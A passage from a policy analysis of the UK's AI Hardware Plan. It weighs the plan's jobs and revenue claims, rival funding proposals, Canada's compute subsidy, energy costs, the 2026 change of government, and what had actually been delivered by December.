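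The sector would also have to find the staff. It employed 16,350 people in 2024/25. At the same revenue per worker, £36 billion in revenue would mean about 56,000 jobs, so "tens of thousands" is consistent with the revenue claim. But the UK government expects the sector to be 10,400 workers short by 2030 even if it grows by only 7 per cent a year. Raising the number of undergraduate bursaries to 500 a year won't close that gap quickly.

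Revenue also overstates what Britain would keep. A British company that sells a chip for £10,000 might pay half to a factory in Taiwan and suppliers of memory and packaging. The sale would count as £10,000 of British revenue but add only £5,000 to the British economy.

The policy doesn't need 5 per cent to be worthwhile. Half of 1 per cent would be $5 billion, more than Arm's total sales in its 2025 financial year, and the state also gets computers for the money it spends on chips. It is harder to judge how much of any success to credit to the state. Nugent (2026) pointed out in *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure* that venture capital firms were already putting money into AI chips before the Plan. Without a government order, Fractile and OLIX might have ended up like Graphcore, or they might have reached the market anyway.

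### Is £1.1 billion too little?

Some technology executives thought the government should spend nearly 20 times as much. On 28 September 2026, senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos, Sopra Steria and other companies published a letter to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and to Narayan. They asked for more than £20 billion over five years for computing, data centres, energy and government procurement (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). They also wanted a "Sovereign AI Capability Plan" within 90 days and a ten-year strategy backed by all the main parties.

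The tech executives argued, in part, that companies can't plan around programmes that change with each minister. They also wanted critical services to avoid relying on any single AI model, which is sensible after the events of June. According to *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026), they warned of a loss of resilience and influence.

The signatories would be well placed to receive some of the money. Cosine, which coordinated the letter, is building Lumen Sovereign and wants public bodies to use British models. HPE built Isambard-AI, and BT is building sovereign data centres with Nscale. They know the industry well, but their commercial interests presumably influenced what they were willing to sign.

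At Isambard-AI's cost of about £41,000 per chip, £20 billion would buy roughly 490,000 chips, more than twice as many as in SpaceX's Colossus 1. A British company could train a frontier model on a machine that size, but the machine would need around 500 megawatts of electricity, and the company would need a team able to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its rivals would also keep expanding during the five years the money lasted. The letter also spreads the money over several other purposes, so the real machine would be smaller.

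Critics also complain that the government avoids risk. In October, *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog* (Koopman, 2026) reported a warning that Britain could fall behind unless ministers took greater risks on startups. They could do that without a larger budget. The Sovereign AI Fund could give 5 million GPU hours to one very promising company instead of making smaller awards to ten. If the company failed, ministers would have to defend the decision in Parliament, which probably explains why they prefer to divide the hours among more companies.

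### Is the money going to the right things?

Chatham House, the foreign affairs think tank, disagreed with the executives. In July it advised the incoming prime minister that Britain should not try to out-build the United States or China because "money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular". Under its proposal, critical services would come first and startups would share only the surplus.

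Chatham House's priorities would reverse the present order, in which the AIRR mainly serves universities and startups. If the government accepted these priorities, it would probably have to take hours away from the Fund's companies or build more capacity before it could give them more hours.

Chatham House also expected AI to become cheap, and computing would then no longer limit the economy. A biotechnology company might use AI to design a thousand promising molecules in a week, then wait a year for laboratory space to test them. Chatham House therefore wanted the government to look for shortages of energy, grid connections, factories and laboratories, and to make NHS data safely available to AI developers. This argument is persuasive for companies such as Prima Mente, which need good medical data at least as much as chips, but less so for Cursive, whose product is the model itself.

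The Tony Blair Institute would put planning and energy reform first. It argues that private companies can't build data centres quickly enough under current rules, even in the government's special zones for data centres. The institute's biggest donor is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing and is part of an industry that would benefit from these reforms.

The figures support the institute on scale. DSIT has published McKinsey projections that Britain could be 5 gigawatts short of computing capacity by 2030. At 30 megawatts, the planned AIRR supercomputer would cover about 0.6 per cent of that shortfall. Only private data centres could close that gap, so the case for the public machine depends on who gets to use it and what they do with it.

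### Canada's alternative

Canada helps startups another way, by paying part of their computing bills. Its AI Compute Access Fund, worth up to C$300 million, opened to applications in June 2025. Small and medium-sized companies choose a commercial provider, and the government contributes up to C$5 million per project. It pays up to two-thirds of the cost of Canadian computing and up to half the cost of foreign computing.

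The 335,000 GPU hours in the average request to the Sovereign AI Fund would cost a British startup about £1.4 million at £4.20 an hour. Under Canada's higher subsidy rate, the state would pay about £940,000 and the company £470,000. The startup could begin as soon as a provider had chips free, without waiting for capacity in Bristol.

The company's one-third share would also discourage exaggerated requests, because each extra hour would cost it £1.40. However, a startup with no money couldn't pay that share. UKRI's matching rules also require a contribution, but firms can meet them with salaries they already pay.

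Which method is cheaper for taxpayers depends on how much the public machine is used. With £20 million, a government paying two-thirds of the price could support about 7 million GPU hours. Spread over five years of constant use, Isambard-AI cost about 94p per GPU hour. If electricity and staff brought that to £1.50, the same £20 million would cover about 13 million hours. Isambard-AI loses this advantage if it does useful work less than about half the time, or if its chips become outdated well before the five years end.

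Canada's subsidy does less for sovereignty. Much of the money is likely to reach American cloud companies, and the chips are mostly American whichever provider a startup chooses. But the higher rate for Canadian computing gives domestic providers an advantage, and Britain could do the same with its own long-promised cloud credits. The fund is part of a C$2 billion strategy that also pays for a new public supercomputer.

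### What expensive electricity means for the policy

British industrial users have in recent years paid about four times as much for electricity as American ones. OpenAI cited energy costs when it paused Stargate UK, its planned data centre project, according to IT Pro's *UK firms ponder offshoring AI workloads as energy costs surge*. In a CUDO Compute survey of 700 people who make decisions about AI, a third said energy costs were limiting their ability to expand its use. CUDO rents out computing power, so it has an interest in where customers run their work. Its chief executive, Matt Hawkins, predicted that companies would move abroad if that was cheaper, "regardless of sovereignty ambitions".

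Other evidence, apparently from the same survey, counts against that prediction. TechRound reports that 31 per cent of the organisations were giving priority to computing under national or regional control, even at a higher price. Organisations can easily say this in a survey, though, and the results don't show how much extra any of them has paid.

For a startup that rents chips, electricity is a small part of the bill. A GPU and its share of the supporting equipment use about a kilowatt. At an illustrative 20p per kilowatt-hour, that is 20p an hour out of a rental price of about £4.20. American electricity at a quarter of the price would save 15p an hour, or less than 4 per cent of the rental price, and few founders would move a company to save that much.

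Electricity bills are much larger for the owner of a large data centre. Running the planned AIRR supercomputer at 30 megawatts all year would cost about £53 million at 20p per kilowatt-hour, or £13 million at a quarter of that price. Over five years the difference is almost £200 million, more than the government has agreed to pay Fractile, OLIX and Lumai for their chips. If those chips use much less power than GPUs for the same work, as the companies hope, lower electricity bills could recover some of what the government spends on them.

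Grid capacity may be a harder limit than price. Data centres use 18 per cent of the electricity in west London, and a shortage of grid capacity now restricts new housing and commercial building there, according to Oxford Economics. A new supercomputer could go to a part of the country with spare power, since researchers log in remotely.

The same reasoning applies across borders. DSIT acknowledged in 2025 that training can generally take place overseas, because a round-trip signal delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter. It made exceptions for fields with sensitive data, such as health and defence. A startup without sensitive data could therefore train its model on cheap hydroelectric power in Norway, a close ally, then run the finished model on British machines.

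## Did the plan survive the change of government, and what was delivered?

The AI Hardware Plan outlasted the government that launched it, but six months later most of its money was not yet under contract. Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, two weeks after the launch. Andy Burnham, also from Labour, became prime minister on 20 July.

Burnham's ministers kept the Plan and its £1.1 billion headline figure. The UK government has labelled the Plan's web page as a publication of the "Starmer Labour government", which is routine archiving and doesn't mean that ministers have dropped the policy. Public computing had fared worse in the previous change of government. In August 2024, a month after Labour won power, ministers shelved £500 million that the Conservatives had promised for the AIRR and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that nobody had budgeted for either.

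### Who runs it now

Liz Kendall, who had launched the Plan, left the government on the day Burnham took office (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Burnham broke up her department, DSIT, the next day.

Most of the Plan went to BIST, under the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) describes a September letter from three ministers that gives BIST responsibility for semiconductors and for AI growth, investment and infrastructure. That should cover the chip orders and the supercomputer. Overall AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Lord Vallance, the former science minister, chairs a new AI Taskforce there.

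It is less clear which department is responsible for the Sovereign AI Fund. BIST is responsible for AI investment, but the Cabinet Office has announced several of the Fund's investments. Kanishka Narayan works for both departments and now attends Cabinet, so he is the obvious minister to ask about the Fund. He is also the main source of continuity, since he was already AI minister when Starmer gave his speech.

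Seven weeks after the break-up, ministers admitted that a few policy areas still had no department and some staff didn't know where they would work. 虎嗅网's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the changes, cites Institute for Government findings from earlier reorganisations that a new department costs about £15 million to set up and more than that in lost productivity, and that one business department took two years to work normally.

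The Plan's first deadline, the summer award of the chip contracts, fell during the change of government. The award slipped to December, and ministers don't seem to have explained why. Moving the responsible officials to another department in July probably contributed to the delay.

### From sovereignty to "reindustrialisation"

In June, Kendall presented the Plan as a way to back British companies and build "sovereign capability". By December, Reynolds was presenting the chip contracts as part of a "mission to reindustrialise Britain", and the government opened its announcement with the 450 jobs it expected the contracts to create.

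Part of this is a change in wording. The June Plan also promised jobs and growth, and in December ministers still wanted to reduce Britain's reliance on overseas technology. Chatham House had noted in July that this aim was reportedly emerging in Burnham's thinking.

But sovereignty and the new aim of reindustrialisation can favour different spending. A chip order that makes Britain's computers less dependent on a foreign supplier helps sovereignty even if it creates few jobs, whereas the number and location of jobs matter much more for reindustrialisation. On 8 December, the Cabinet Office named South Wales, the North East and Scotland's Central Belt as established industrial clusters. The three companies with chip contracts have their main offices in London, Bristol and Oxford. Their chips will probably be made abroad, so most of the British jobs are likely to be in design. The £9.8 million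 AIRR Foundry at Durham fits the new aim better, although it is for demonstrating hardware rather than manufacturing it.

Startups that need GPU hours have less to gain from the new emphasis. The Cabinet Office listed six months of achievements under five headings, from "Buying British" to "Building British", but did not include the doubled computing time.

### Promises and results

| Promise in June 2026 | Promised date | Position in early December 2026 |
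|---|---|---|
| £150m order for inference chips | Summer 2026 | Contracts worth £146.8m announced on 6 December; hardware still to come |
| £250m order for other specialised hardware | After the first order | No competition announced |
| Site for the £750m supercomputer | None given | Call for possible hosts closed on 10 August; no host announced |
| Supercomputer in service | First part in early 2028, full service in 2029–30 | No tender or supplier announced for its core |
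| Doubled AIRR time for the Fund's startups | None given | No hours published; initial application round closed |
| £120m for hardware innovation | None given | Testing lab at work; £35m of research funding calls, which may be part of this |
| Up to £150m for the Playground Global fund | None given | No completed deal announced |
| Undergraduate bursaries | 400 in 2026–27 | 700 students have bursaries, probably counting two years together |
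| £12m doctoral centre and support for 500 PhD students | None given | No student numbers announced |
| £18m for hardware security research | None given | lowRISC, a non-profit chip developer, to run a new lab |

The bursaries seem to be on schedule. The UK government had planned 300 for 2025–26 and 400 for 2026–27, which add up to the 700 students that ministers reported. If ministers got the figure by adding those two numbers, 300 of the students had their bursaries before the Plan existed.

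The supercomputer has made the least progress for its size. DSIT opened the call for hosts on 17 July, three days before Burnham took office, according to BTW Media's *UK opens host site EOI*. The call was only a request for information. DSIT told applicants that it might shortlist some of them for a later selection process, and that it would buy the machine separately. DSIT's secretary of state was to make the final choice of host, but that post no longer existed when officials last updated the notice on 29 July, so presumably Reynolds will now decide.

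The host will have little more than a year to prepare for the first phase. Even Isambard-AI, an unusually quick project, took almost two years. A host with an empty hall and 10 megawatts of spare power might still be ready in time, but one that needs a new building or grid connection almost certainly won't. DSIT has relaxed one requirement by giving the host until December 2028, several months after the first users are due, to obtain some of the security certificates.

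About £603 million of the £750 million is still without a contract. Adding the Playground money brings the total to £753 million, or two-thirds of the Plan.

### The £300 million "delivered"

On 8 December, Narayan said the government had "delivered" over £300 million for computing hardware since launching the Plan. The Cabinet Office did not publish a breakdown. The total in the table includes the public sums the Cabinet Office named but not the £750 million for the supercomputer, which would take it far above £300 million.

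| Item | Amount | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chip contracts | £146.8m | Contracts awarded; the companies still have to supply the hardware |
| Semiconductor skills programme | £48m | Money committed; some of it paid to students |
| Calls for research on energy-efficient computing | £35m | Funding offered; amount awarded not given |
| Scaling Inference Lab expansion | £25m | £20m committed in June, £5m added on 8 December |
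| Hardware security research | £18m | Money committed; lab announced on 8 December |
| AIRR Foundry | £9.8m | Announced on 8 December |
| **Total** | **£282.6m** | |

A £3 million schools programme is probably part of the £48 million, which was always meant to include work in schools. Counting it separately would raise the total to £285.6 million.

Ministers could have reached £300 million in two ways. They could have added Amazon's cloud credits for chip designers, which would bring the total to as much as £307.6 million, although the credits are private support and £25 million is only their upper limit. Or they could have counted the shares that the Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank bought in hardware companies. The government has not published what the two paid, but stakes in Fractile and OLIX could easily account for the missing £17.4 million.

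The list of companies also includes Callosum, which received the Fund's first investment in April, before the Plan. Any money from that investment would fall outside the six months.

The government has not delivered most of this total. About half is the value of the chip contracts, which are an achievement because the companies now have a customer. But the state has not yet received the hardware, and nobody outside government seems to know how much it has paid in advance. Most of the rest is money that ministers have promised to programmes. They announced the Foundry and the extra £5 million for the lab in the same release as the £300 million. Without those two items, the named sums come to £267.8 million.

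Some of the money also predates the Plan, including the first £100 million for chips and probably about £35 million of the £48 million for skills.

By early December, students had received bursaries, public investors had bought shares, and a lab was running AI work on British hardware. The government has not published how much it spent on any of these in those six months. It would have been more accurate to say that it had committed about £280 million, roughly half of it through contracts.

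### The October Budget

The new chancellor, John Healey, gave AI more money on 28 October but cut the budgets that pay for projects such as the supercomputer. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the AI package at more than £700 million, for AI safety and British technology companies. The package included £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026). That is a 12 per cent increase on the Fund's original £500 million. The AI Security Institute received £120 million.

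The cuts apply to capital budgets, which pay for research and for long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers. In June, Starmer's government had taken 1 per cent from every department's capital budget to help pay for defence. Healey took another 1 per cent for 2027–28 to 2029–30, as Coe (2026) explained in *The Budget*. Those are the years when the state expects to build the supercomputer.

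If BIST spread the combined 2 per cent cut evenly, the £750 million machine would lose at most £15 million. BIST could instead protect the supercomputer and cut other research, or delay the second chip order, which would be one of the easier things to postpone because it has no supplier yet. Reynolds said in October that some of the defence money had to come from DSIT's former budget, but ministers have not publicly linked any particular cut to the Hardware Plan. In December they were still promising the full £750 million.

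### What Parliament and the auditors have examined

Parliament has paid more attention to the break-up of DSIT than to the Plan's results. In July, peers used an urgent question to press the new government on its AI funding and strategy (Saran, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked Reynolds for the budgets and liabilities that BIST had inherited, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). A full answer would help show how much of the Plan's money moved to BIST.

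Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, warned that the changes risked "fragmenting these vital policy areas" (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). Her concern is reasonable for this policy, because BIST builds the computers while the Cabinet Office decides the overall AI strategy. Sharing a minister should help, provided the two secretaries of state agree. At hearings on DSIT's break-up on 15 September, the committee heard from the Startup Coalition, the Royal Society and the Institute for Government, among others.

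Onwurah also questioned the governance of ARIA, which funds the Scaling Inference Lab. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a job at Anthropic and at first intended to keep both roles. Anthropic could gain from early knowledge of which new chips work well, so the conflict of interest was relevant to the Plan. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September but agreed to stay until 6 November. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told the committee that Clifford should withdraw from decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and that ARIA would report to BIST every fortnight on any use of these safeguards.

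The National Audit Office (NAO), which checks government spending for Parliament, does not appear to have examined the Hardware Plan. In March, before the plan's launch, it reviewed DSIT's research infrastructure, including the separate £750 million supercomputer for Edinburgh. Progress on it had been too slow, according to the NAO's *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags*, and the existing machine will close 13 months before its replacement is ready. The AIRR machine has a similar budget and was at an earlier stage in December, so the same problems could easily recur.

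### The missing figures on startup computing

There is no public figure for how many GPU hours the Fund's startups have used, and the government has not published the total it has awarded them. When Sovereign AI announced the doubling in June, it said startups had requested 67 million hours, but not what amount it was doubling or when the increase would take effect. Nobody outside government can therefore check whether the doubling has happened.

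Ministers usually report the number of projects instead. In February, Narayan told Parliament that the AIRR had supported more than 350. That count is a poor measure of how much computing was allocated, because a Gateway project can get at most 10,000 GPU hours, while the largest award in this year's open access call was 1.4 million.

The operators almost certainly have the missing usage figures. Supercomputers normally record how many chips each job uses and for how long, because staff need those records to enforce users' limits. BIST could publish a quarterly total for the Fund's companies without revealing what each one was working on.
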